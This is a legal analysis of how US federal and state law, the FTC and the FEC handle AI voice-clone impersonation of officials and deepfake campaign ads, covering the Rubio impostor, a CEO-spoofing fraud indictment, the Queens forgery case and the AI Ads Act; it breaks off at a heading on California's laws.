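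The Rubio impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in mid-June, with a display name that looked like a State Department email address. The details come from a cable the department sent to its posts abroad on July 3, which CBS News obtained and reported in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails, and one received a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The department thought the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts". It saw no direct cyber threat to itself, according to Capital Brief.

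In December 2025 the FBI widened its warning about the impersonations. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* traced the activity back to 2023 and listed members of Congress, senior state officials, White House staff and Cabinet members among those impersonated. A typical impostor opens with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. Some then offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. Later requests include a code that lets the impostor copy the target's contact list, a passport scan, an introduction to someone else, and a wire transfer to a foreign bank.

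The impersonations continued in August 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged a few texts with someone he took for Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, before he grew suspicious and reported it, according to the New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026). An official said that nobody had hacked Wiles's devices this time (Hallas, *UK prime minister mistakenly texts Susie Wiles impersonator*, 2026). The Associated Press's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) looks back at the Wiles and Rubio cases but mentions no arrests. Nobody has shown publicly that the same person was behind any two of these episodes.

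### Acting as the secretary of state

Section 912, the ban on posing as a federal officer, is the closest match. Prosecutors could easily prove the pretence, since Rubio is a federal officer and the impostor obviously knew they were not Rubio. They would also have to show that the impostor acted in the role or used it to demand or obtain something of value. The maximum sentence is three years.

There is little public evidence on this second requirement, because the State Department has not released the voicemails. If a message said only "please call me back on Signal", a defence lawyer could argue that the impostor had done nothing as secretary of state. But contacting foreign ministers is a large part of a secretary of state's job, so a voicemail that raised a matter between the two governments would look like an official act. Kramer's Biden call, by contrast, asked people to save their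 votes, and a president has no official power over how people vote in a primary.

The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943) helps the prosecution. The defendants had allegedly posed as FBI agents to find out where someone was. The law then required an "intent to defraud", and the justices held that this meant only using deceit to try to make people do something they would not otherwise have done. The victim did not have to lose any money. Congress dropped the phrase from the statute in 1948, and appeals courts have since disagreed about whether prosecutors must still prove that intent. Even if they must, they could probably do so against the Rubio impostor under the *Lepowitch* definition, since foreign ministers would not ordinarily discuss diplomacy with a stranger.

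The other route, proving a demand for a "thing of value", may be even easier if the impostor asked for information. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 1980 that information can be a thing of value under section 912. A demand is enough, even if no one complied.

Prosecutors still bring impersonation cases that involve no AI. *Arrested man allegedly impersonated NSA elite hacking unit, Supreme Court chief justice* (Starks, 2026) reports that a grand jury in Indiana indicted Joshua Culver in July 2026 on four counts of false impersonation and one of using a judge's forged signature. Culver allegedly told a county sheriff's office that he was a National Security Agency officer and could "take adverse action" unless it gave him information, including where his biological daughter was. The indictment also describes a fake directive on official letterhead ordering county officials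 to drop a case against him. If prosecutors prove those facts, Culver both acted in the role he claimed and made demands in it. Prosecutors could build a similar case against the Rubio impostor if they had a name and the recordings.

### When the impostor wants money, and when not

Wire fraud is a much more serious charge than false personation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant schemed to obtain money or property by lying about something important, intended to defraud, and used an interstate or international communication to carry out the scheme. They do not have to prove that the scheme succeeded. A Signal voicemail from abroad to an American governor would satisfy the communication requirement.

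The difficulty is whether the information sought counts as "property". In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of two people who had lied about why they closed lanes to a busy New Jersey bridge, because their aim was to punish a mayor rather than to obtain money or property. Information can count as property when it belongs to a business and has commercial value. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. A foreign minister's views on trade talks, for example, seem closer to those plans than to a trade secret.

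A wire fraud charge would probably fail if the Rubio impostor wanted only diplomatic information. It would fit easily if the impostor had asked for a transfer to a foreign bank, one of the requests on the FBI's December list. It would also fit the Wiles impostor, if reports of requests for cash are right. An impostor who tricked someone into handing over a login code and then used it would face a charge under a separate federal law against breaking into computers.

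Aggravated identity theft applies when someone knowingly uses another real person's "means of identification", without lawful authority, while committing one of a list of other felonies. It adds a fixed two years in prison to the sentence for the other crime. The statutory definition of a means of identification includes a name and a "voice print". Prosecutors would not need to resolve whether an AI clone counts as a voice print, because the Rubio account used his name. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court also required that the misuse of identity be at the crux of the crime, so padding a medical bill does not become identity theft just because the bill has a patient's name on it. Impersonation easily passes that test because the deception is about who is speaking.

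The extra two years for identity theft apply only alongside certain felonies, which include wire fraud and computer break-ins but not false personation under section 912. If the impostor only got people to talk, prosecutors could charge only false personation, which carries at most three years. If the impostor had persuaded someone to send $500, prosecutors could charge wire fraud and add the two years for identity theft. Federal law therefore punishes the theft of a small sum much more heavily than an attempt to get secrets from a foreign minister, unless prosecutors can use the espionage laws or show that a foreign government directed the caller.

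### Governors, sheriffs and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 912 covers only the impersonation of people who act under the authority of the United States. Courts have read that phrase to include members of Congress. In 1916 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David Lamar, a Wall Street speculator who had posed as a congressman. But governors, mayors and county sheriffs work for state or local governments, so a caller who cloned one of their voices would not violate the section.

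The gap matters because many of the fakes involve state and local officials. The FBI's December warning covered senior state officials. In October 2026 News Facts Network's *Scammers Use AI Clone of Florida Sheriff to Threaten Residents With Arrest* described calls that reportedly used a sheriff's cloned voice. If the caller demands money, federal prosecutors can still use the wire fraud law, which doesn't depend on whom the caller pretends to be. If the caller wants information or a favour, the case normally falls under state law. In New York, for instance, it is a misdemeanour to pretend to be a public servant in order to make someone submit to that authority, hand over funds or otherwise act on the pretence.

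The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has a rule that forbids anyone to pose "materially and falsely" in commerce as a government body or one of its officers, or to misrepresent that a government has endorsed them. The rule took effect on April 1, 2024. It covers federal, state, local and tribal governments, and its definition of "officer" includes ordinary employees. A companion provision protects businesses from impersonation.

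The FTC wrote the rule mainly to get victims' money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to recover money for defrauded consumers, but it can still seek refunds in court when a scammer breaks a specific FTC rule. It can also seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but not prison sentences.

"Materially" has a narrow meaning here. The pretence must be likely to affect someone's choices or conduct about goods or services. A fake tax official who sells a bogus debt settlement breaks the rule. The scammers described in a July 2026 FBI warning very probably break it too. They pose as FBI staff and use AI-generated videos to cheat people who have already lost money to fraud. The Rubio messages offered nothing for sale and asked nobody to pay a bill, so the rule does not seem to apply to them. It also does not apply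 to the Biden call, which was about voting.

In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, such as relatives and celebrities. More than a year later, it had not adopted the extension. The FTC also raised the question of whether makers of cloning tools should be liable for knowingly supplying scammers. The extended rule would still have applied only to commerce.

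### Voice clones that did lead to charges

Federal prosecutors have had more success when a voice clone led to a payment. In November 2026 a judge in Florida sentenced David Anthony Sanchez to 47 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Sanchez had posed as N3ON, a popular streamer, to the organisers of a cryptocurrency project. He set up fake accounts, signed agreements as N3ON and sent a cloned voice message confirming that the streamer would take part, according to Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026). The organisers sent him about $260,000. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and the fixed two-year term for aggravated identity theft probably accounts for about half of his sentence.

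In a much larger case at an earlier stage, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on November 5, 2026, against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom they accuse of stealing about $129 million from companies around the world between 2024 and 2026. The Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The department calls the technology "super intelligence," but the indictment is about cloned voices and faces.

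The alleged scheme relied on two impersonations. An employee, often in the accounts department, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes the face, according to the Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The fake executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the defendants also impersonated, for payment instructions. The lawyer's involvement would have made the request seem better checked than it was. Soall, who usually played the lawyer, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

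The alleged victims include a Missouri hospital that lost nearly $5 million, a Florida pet food company that lost $5.2 million and a British technology company that lost $11.5 million, according to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026). The six victims whose losses have been reported account for roughly $32 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. The money went to accounts in countries including Spain, Greece, Singapore and China, and the defendants then converted it into cryptocurrency, according to *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026).

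The charges are mostly the ones discussed above: wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. Together they carry up to 104 years in prison. Police in Spain arrested Soall on June 17 and Hazan on August 5, and police in the United Kingdom arrested Sheetrit on September 7. As of the November announcement, American requests to extradite all three were pending. None has yet answered the allegations in an American court.

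Prosecutors don't need a law about AI to charge impersonators who take people's money. They need to prove only that the defendants lied about who they were to get it, and each transfer gives investigators a bank account to start from. The Rubio voicemails left investigators with a Signal account and very little else. If the caller was in another country, even a reliable identification might not lead to a trial, a problem that also arises with foreign influence operations.

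Some members of Congress nevertheless want heavier penalties. The House was already considering a bill to raise them when the FBI issued its first warning, according to NTD's *Malicious Actors Using AI to Impersonate Voices of Senior US Officials* (2025). In November 2025 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in the House. It would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI and specifically punish using AI to impersonate federal officials. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

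A longer maximum sentence would probably achieve little, since fraud with a cloned voice already carries up to 20 years and nobody has caught the Rubio impostor. Two smaller changes would fill gaps: adding section 912 to the list of felonies that trigger the identity theft law, and protecting state officials from impersonation across state lines.

### Forged endorsements in Queens

A free-speech defence has almost no chance in the $129 million case, since *Alvarez* does not protect lies told to obtain money. The defence is nearly as weak for someone who pretends to be Rubio to a foreign minister, because courts have upheld section 912 against such challenges. It might be somewhat stronger for a prankster. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with a man posing as the prime minister of Armenia, and the audio later became public. An American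 comedian who did the same to show that a politician was gullible could claim it was satire, though the politician would still have been deceived.

The objection becomes serious when the lie is meant to win votes. On June 24, 2026, police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi, a Republican who had lost a race for the New York City Council the year before. Queens district attorney Melinda Katz charged him with third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments over posts that were largely on Facebook and Instagram. He faces up to two years in prison, according to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026).

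Prosecutors say that Rinaldi invented endorsements. One post claimed the support of the Queens Jewish Alliance and used the group's real logo. Another showed a fake *New York Post* story in which Robert Holden, then a Democratic council member, crossed party lines to back him, with a doctored photo of Holden shaking Rinaldi's hand. The complaint quotes the instruction that Rinaldi allegedly typed to make the photo, "face swap the man on the left". That is unusually good evidence of intent, since someone who edits a photo by hand leaves no written instruction. Prosecutors also point to AI-generated videos in which a police precinct and an elementary school seemed to endorse him.

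New York's forgery law, which is much older than AI tools, punishes anyone who falsely makes or alters a "written instrument" with intent to defraud, deceive or injure. Written instruments include online writing that someone could use to a person's advantage or disadvantage. The law fits the fake *Post* story well because forgery is a lie about who made a document. It would fit a cloned voicemail poorly because a voicemail isn't written.

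It also suits some of the Rinaldi posts better than others. According to the complaint, he made pictures of his Democratic opponent, Lynn Schulman, in a shirt reading "Hot Girls for Zohran", a reference to Mayor Zohran Mamdani. His instructions suggest that he hoped to turn voters in a largely Jewish neighbourhood against her. The pictures may be a nasty lie about Schulman's views, but they are not presented as documents she wrote. Some viewers would take them for photographs and others for a crude joke. If a jury can convict Rinaldi for them, a jury could also convict the makers of many political memes.

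Rinaldi told the Associated Press that the case "strikes at the heart of our First Amendment freedoms", though he would not say whether he had made the posts. He has the better argument on one point, since prosecutors do not have to show that he took anyone's money. He allegedly wanted votes, and most dishonest campaigning involves the intent to "deceive" that the law requires. The case also closely fits Justice Breyer's worry about selective prosecution, since Katz is an elected Democrat and Rinaldi ran against a Democrat. Nothing in the public record suggests that party loyalty influenced the charges, but if the courts allow them, a less scrupulous prosecutor could use the same law against a political opponent.

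Katz can answer that whether the Queens Jewish Alliance endorsed Rinaldi is a question of fact, which a court can decide without judging a political opinion. The fake also used the group's name and logo without permission, which injured someone other than the voters. New York's highest court has shown one way to limit such cases. In 2014 it ruled on a man who had sent emails in the names of scholars he disliked, and held that the related crime of criminal impersonation does not cover every benefit or injury, however slight. A judge who read the forgery law the same way could keep the charges over the fake endorsements and dismiss any based on the shirt.

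New York also has a 2024 law on deepfakes in campaign material, which requires a disclosure and lets a candidate depicted in a fake ask a court to stop it. Schulman could have used this law, but Holden may not have been able to, because the right belongs to candidates and he was a sitting council member, not Rinaldi's opponent.

Press coverage seems to stop at the June arrest, so it isn't clear whether a judge has ruled on the free-speech objection. Rinaldi's stronger arguments would be about particular posts. Susan Tomsha-Miguel lost her case over a forged letterhead in 2014, and a real organisation's logo on an endorsement it never gave is hard to distinguish from that.

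## Synthetic campaign ads and the Federal Election Commission

Jonathan Rinaldi would not say whether he had made the fake endorsements in Queens. In races for the United States Senate, by contrast, campaigns and party committees publish deepfakes of their opponents under their own names. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, is the obvious agency to object. It is separate from the FCC, which fined Steve Kramer. The FEC has a rule against impersonation in campaigns, but the rule is poorly suited to these ads, and from May 2025 through the November 2026 midterms the agency had too few members to enforce it.

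### Schumer, Ossoff and Talarico

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, posted a video in which Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and says that each day of the shutdown "gets better for us". Schumer had said this to the news outlet Punchbowl a week earlier, but the NRSC used AI to make the footage of him saying it in the halls of the Senate. The only label was a small watermark in the bottom right corner. The video had almost 500,000 views on X by the same afternoon, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The committee's earlier AI ads had attracted a few thousand views each.

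A month later the Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, made a video of Jon Ossoff, the Democrat whose seat Collins was seeking. The campaign wrote the whole speech, animated Ossoff's official portrait, and added an AI version of his voice. The fake Ossoff announces that he has just voted to keep the government shut down, a vote the real Ossoff did cast. He also says he has "only seen a farm on Instagram" and dismisses people on food aid because they don't come to his fundraisers.

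Murphy (2025), in *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one*, describes a call from a friend who was incredulous that the senator would say what he appeared to say in a deepfake video. The video had an AI label, but on phones a caption covered it until viewers opened the video full screen and clicked again. A Collins campaign spokesman was unapologetic and promised that Collins would be "at the forefront" of new tactics.

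In March 2026 the NRSC released an 85-second ad featuring a lifelike deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The deepfake faces the camera and reads Talarico's real old tweets about race, religion and transgender issues. Between tweets, it praises them with lines such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that Talarico had ever made the remarks between the tweets. Someone familiar with the committee's thinking told CNN that the ad used "Talarico's real words", but had no comment on the added remarks.

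A narrator calls the Talarico ad a "dramatic reading", and the words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for almost all of it, in small, mostly faint letters. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, missed them the first time he watched. Texas makes some political deepfakes a crime, but only in the 30 days before an election, so the ad came out months too early for that law to apply in the November race.

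The Ossoff video is the easiest of the three to condemn, since the campaign invented all of it, but it is also the closest to an obvious joke. The Talarico ad may well mislead more people, because anyone who doubts it and looks up the tweets will find that they are genuine, and may then assume that the gushing remarks between them are too. Even the Schumer video changes the impression a true quotation gives, because a grin in a Senate hallway suggests a mood that the written words do not.

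Republicans have used such fakes against each other as well. In the Texas primary, Ken Paxton's campaign showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman and disclosed the AI in small text at the end. Cornyn's campaign showed another rival, Wesley Hunt, holding a Pomeranian to suggest that he was a "show dog", and did not disclose the AI. Democrats have posted AI videos too. California Governor Gavin Newsom posted one of President Trump crying in handcuffs, though few people would mistake it for news footage.

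### What the rule forbids

The FEC's rule appears in the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) as section 30124 of title 52. It has two parts:

- **Part (a)** binds only candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. They may not fraudulently present themselves, or a committee they control, as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party.
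- **Part (b)** binds everyone. Nobody may fraudulently claim to speak or act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

Congress passed part (a) in 1976, four years after the dirty tricks of the 1972 presidential race. In that race, one of President Nixon's operatives sent Florida voters a smear against two Democrats on the letterhead of a third, Edmund Muskie. Congress added part (b) in 2002.

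The FEC has mostly used part (a) against similar deception involving stationery. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* describes a case from the 2000 election. The campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for a House seat in California, attacked her Democratic opponent in a letter with the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of the real sender was a line in tiny print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law.

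Under part (b), a federal court in Texas ruled in 2010 against the founder of the "Republican Victory Committee", who had raised nearly $50,000 by passing the group off as an official arm of the party.

In both cases the reader was wrong about who had sent the message. Viewers of the Collins video could see that it came from Collins's account, but some wrongly believed that Ossoff had said the words.

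### Two petitions and a rule that binds nobody

In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC to confirm its view that part (a) already covered deepfakes of opponents. The first step, publishing a notice inviting comments, requires four votes out of six. FEC (2023) reported that the notice failed on June 22. The vote was 3–3, with the three Republican commissioners against. One of them, Allen Dickerson, argued that the agency had no jurisdiction and that the petitioners "should take this up with Congress", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny*. Commissioners also complained that the petition did not name the regulation it wanted to change.

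Public Citizen tried again three weeks later, this time naming the regulation, in its *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation"* (2023). Fifty members of Congress urged the commission to take comments, and this time all six commissioners voted to do so, as Roll Call's *Effort to regulate 'deepfake' political ads moves forward* (2023) reported. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and then deliberated for about a year.

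On September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the commissioners decided not to write a regulation. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), they chose to apply existing law case by case and adopted an interpretive rule, an agency's statement of what the law already means.

The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) explains that the statute on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral", so a campaign that fraudulently claims to act for an opponent breaks the law whether it uses AI, a forged signature or a doctored document. The document also states that it does not bind the commission or the public.

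The dispute was over whether a fake video of an opponent is the kind of fraud the statute describes. Hardly anyone had argued that AI-made fraud should be exempt. The interpretive rule does not directly resolve the dispute, but it frames the legal question as whether someone falsely "holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate. That wording favours the commissioners who read the statute narrowly.

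### False speaker or false picture

Public Citizen's reading depends on the idea that the maker of a deepfake purports to speak "for" the person it depicts. Public Citizen argues that the Collins campaign is the real speaker in the Ossoff video but conceals this by using Ossoff's likeness, and that it therefore misrepresents itself as speaking for Ossoff on a matter that damages him, which part (a) forbids. Public Citizen would exempt parody that is not meant to deceive and any deepfake with a sufficiently prominent notice that the events are fictitious.

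Cooksey, a Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, read part (a) as a rule about the source of a message. Under his reading, a campaign breaks the rule by passing off its own message as the opponent's, but not merely by inventing things about the opponent. He cited a 1993 case about a satirical mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate. The commission found no fraud of this kind because a disclaimer identified the real sender.

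In a 2014 case about a website that attacked a candidate named Aanestad, the FEC reasoned that the site would have had to pose as Aanestad's own. Cooksey thought a deepfake of an opponent was closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most limits on political speech, had made the same point in its comments to the FEC, writing that the agency "has no statutory authority for regulating defamation."

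Cooksey's reading fits the statute's text better. The statute forbids a candidate to misrepresent "himself", and a campaign that posts a fake of an opponent on its own account is misrepresenting somebody else. His reading also avoids a constitutional problem. A ban on forging an opponent's letters resembles the impersonation laws that survived *Alvarez*, while a ban on false depictions of an opponent would require officials to judge the truth of campaign speech, a concern Justice Breyer raised in that case.

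Cooksey's own footnotes give Public Citizen some support. They quote the FEC's 2002 explanation of the rule, which gives the example of a candidate who sends out letters full of damaging statements and "fraudulently attributes them to the opponent." The fake Ossoff speech is similar, except that people who receive the letter believe the opponent sent it, whereas the speech was posted on the campaign's own account. A stranger can easily repost the clip without the account name, leaving Ossoff as the only apparent speaker. But the FEC would have to show that the campaign intended this, and posting the clip on its own account, however poorly labelled, is evidence that it did not.

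Some of Cooksey's other reasons are weaker now than when he gave them. He described the worries about AI in campaigns as mostly theoretical and wrote that the FEC had not yet handled an enforcement case involving AI, which was fair in September 2024. He also relied on Public Citizen's concession that careful viewers could still spot a fake. Eighteen months later, Farid called the Talarico ad "hyper-realistic" and doubted that most people would immediately recognise it as fake.

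Cooksey also argued that the FEC lacked power over AI ads because members of Congress had introduced bills to grant it. This is weak evidence, since members often propose bills to settle a doubt about existing law. But his argument from the text doesn't depend on any of this, and a court would have to address it however common deepfake ads were.

No court has ruled on the question for AI. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so neither Cooksey's opinion nor the interpretive rule would determine the outcome of a lawsuit.

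### Applying part (a) to real fakes

| Fake | Does part (a) bind the maker? | Did the maker pose as the person depicted or that person's campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Ossoff video, by the Collins campaign | Yes | No, on Cooksey's reading |
| Talarico ad, by the NRSC | No | No |
| Talarico ads, by Citizens for Sanity | No | No |
| Biden robocall, by Steve Kramer | Only if he was acting for a candidate | Yes |

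Collins was running for federal office, so part (a) bound his campaign. The video was also damaging in the FEC's sense, which requires an intention to suppress votes for the misrepresented candidate. It falls outside the rule only because Collins's campaign did not claim to be Ossoff's. If Collins's staff had posted the same video from an account they had opened in the name of Ossoff's campaign, they would very probably have broken the law.

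Under Public Citizen's interpretation, the video is probably illegal as it stands. A label that takes two clicks to find is hardly prominent. The campaign's best defence would be parody, since the lines about farms and fundraisers are certainly exaggerated, but the friend who called Murphy did not take them as a joke.

The Talarico ad falls outside part (a) whatever its content, because the NRSC is neither a candidate nor, on the known facts, a candidate's agent. Texas Republicans had not yet chosen a nominee when the ad appeared, and their runoff was not until late May. The NRSC could have invented every tweet and left off the label without violating part (a). Part (b) applies to the committee only when it asks for money. If the fake Talarico had asked his supporters for $20 and the link had led to the NRSC's account, whoever made the ad would have faced serious legal risk.

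Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, is even further outside the rule's reach. In June 2026 it posted six AI ads mocking Talarico, which had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22 (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*). In one he wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". In an interview that month, Talarico said he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. The singing ad is plainly a parody in form, but it leaves a false impression of his position.

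Public Citizen conceded in its 2023 comments that no FEC regulation under this statute could reach outside groups. Even if the FEC had granted its petition in full, Citizens for Sanity could still have published synthetic ads, and a campaign worried about the rule could have hoped that a friendly group would make one instead.

Kramer's Biden robocall comes much closer than the Ossoff video to falsely speaking on another candidate's behalf, because it used Biden's cloned voice and a Biden supporter's phone number. But part (a) would apply only if Kramer was acting for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, whose campaign denied any part in the calls. Part (b) does not apply because the calls did not ask for money.

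The Schumer video illustrates another limit of part (a), which protects only candidates, parties and the people who work for them. Schumer was not on the ballot in 2026, but as the Democrats' leader in the Senate he might count as an agent of his party. A cabinet secretary who is not running for office would have a much weaker claim. A governor would usually have none, even in a re-election year, because the statute covers candidates for federal office.

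### Nineteen months without a quorum

In 2024 the FEC planned to decide hard questions case by case, but within eight months it had too few members to decide any cases. The commission has six seats and needs four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. Cooksey resigned in January 2025. President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a long-serving Democrat, soon afterwards, and Dickerson left at the end of April. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, left in October to run unsuccessfully for Congress, leaving two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

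Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the commission had lost its quorum before but never for so long. The staff kept processing and publishing finance reports, while more than 300 enforcement matters piled up. Roughly a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

The Schumer, Ossoff and Talarico ads all appeared during this period. Someone who thought the Ossoff video was illegal could file a complaint, but the commission could not vote to investigate it. A campaign unsure whether its own AI ad was lawful could not get an advisory opinion either. That may have been the greater loss, because the rule's meaning was disputed and an advisory opinion would have made the commissioners apply the statute to an actual script.

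There are two other enforcement routes, but neither helps much when the ad is probably legal. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without the FEC. If the FEC fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can ask a federal court to order action, and can sue the alleged violator directly if the commission ignores the order.

On December 1, 2026, the Senate Rules Committee voted along party lines to advance Trump's February nominations of two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on them on the evening of December 7, in a package of more than 100 nominees, and Greenwood expected both to be confirmed. Before the senators had voted, Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform,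 welcomed the restored quorum in its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*. Republicans had a reason to hurry because Democrats will control the Senate from January.

With Stow and Woodson, the FEC would have two members from each party, and because enforcement takes four votes, every case would need all of them. In 2023 the commissioners split along party lines over whether even to invite comments on deepfakes, so all four are unlikely to agree to adopt Public Citizen's reading against either party's campaigns. The five-year limit on a penalty for the Ossoff video does not run out until late 2030, and older cases that are about to expire are more urgent.

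### The broadcast rule that never arrived

In July 2024, while the FEC was considering Public Citizen's petition, the FCC proposed its own disclosure rule for political ads on radio and television. Its Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had pushed for the rule. It would not have banned any ad, but stations would have had to ask each sponsor whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If the sponsor said yes, the station would have had to announce it on air and note it in its existing public file of political ads. The rule would have covered ads about issues as well as ads by candidates, so it would have applied to television ads from outside groups such as Citizens for Sanity.

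Cooksey objected that the FCC was intruding on the FEC's territory, while also arguing that the FEC lacked the power to regulate deceptive AI ads. The two positions are consistent, since Congress can give one agency jurisdiction over a field without giving it every power there, but together they left no federal agency in charge of the problem. Brendan Carr, a Republican member of the FCC, thought the FCC was acting without authority and too close to an election. He also pointed out that viewers would see AI notices on some screens and not on others, with no explanation of the difference.

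Carr was right that the FCC's proposal did not cover social media. It would not have applied to the Schumer and Ossoff videos, which appeared on X, or to the Talarico ad, which also came out online, though it might have discouraged campaigns from moving such clips to television. The proposal also relied on sponsors to answer stations honestly, even though those most willing to deceive voters had the most reason to lie.

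The FCC did not finish the rule before the 2024 election. Carr became chairman when Trump took office in January 2025, and the agency has not issued a final rule since.

### The AI Ads Act

In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced a bill to rewrite section 30124. The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) would make three changes to part (a):

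- It would bind any person, instead of only candidates and those who work for them.
- It would cover false claims to speak for any candidate, party or political committee, "real or fictitious", and drop the requirement that the matter be damaging.
- It would specify that the ban includes fraud by means of AI-generated content.

Khanna's version, the U.S. House's *AI Ads Act* (2026), came three days after Schiff's. The bill's supporters include Public Citizen, the Campaign Legal Center and Common Cause, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026). Schiff's office also says the bill would write bipartisan FEC recommendations into law.

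Extending the rule to any person would fix a defect by covering a caller like Kramer whether or not he was working for a candidate. Nobody would have to show that the call was intimidating, as plaintiffs must under section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act. The rule would also apply to party committees and nonprofits.

But the bill keeps the wording that Cooksey relied on, so a person would still have to "misrepresent himself" as speaking for a candidate. If Cooksey's reading is right, part (a) would apply to the NRSC for the first time, but the NRSC could still run the Talarico ad because the ad carried its logo and the NRSC never claimed to be Talarico's campaign. Citizens for Sanity could continue running its ads for the same reason. On that reading, the AI Ads Act would not ban the AI ads that have caused most of the complaints.

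The sponsors seem to think that it would. Khanna described the bill as a ban on AI content that deceives the public about candidates. The heading of its third section gives that reading some support, since it refers to misrepresentation "of candidates and committees by any person for any purpose", which sounds more like a ban on false depictions. A judge might use the heading to resolve a doubt, but headings don't override the operative text. The clause about AI doesn't settle the question either, because it adds a method of committing the fraud, and the interpretive rule had already confirmed that the method doesn't matter.

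Congress could remove the doubt by forbidding people to fake a candidate's words or conduct. A 2023 Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, took that approach and would have banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI media to influence an election. Such a ban would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment, because it would target false statements in campaigns instead of forged authorship. The AI Ads Act has no separate exception for parody. On the narrow reading it hardly needs one, since a comedian who performs under his own name is not committing fraud about who he is. On the broad reading, satirists would have to rely entirely on the word "fraudulently" for protection.

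The U.S. House's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), from the same month, would instead require political ads to state when generative AI has produced any of their images, audio or video. A disclosure requirement is easier to defend after *Citizens United*, and this one would have covered Cornyn's ad about the Pomeranian. But the NRSC and Collins had already labelled their fakes in some way, so the benefit would depend on whether the law also set how large the label must be and how long it must stay on screen.

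Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Schiff and Khanna could reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the Senate, and decide then whether to keep the word "himself."

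## California's ban on election deepfakes

The AI Ads Act, still pending in Congress, would punish people who pose as a candidate's campaign. California went further in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws against deepfakes of candidates. Assembly Bill (AB) 2839 let people sue anyone who spread such a deepfake near an election, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label it. By the end of August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court in Sacramento had ruled against both laws. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

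### The Harris video

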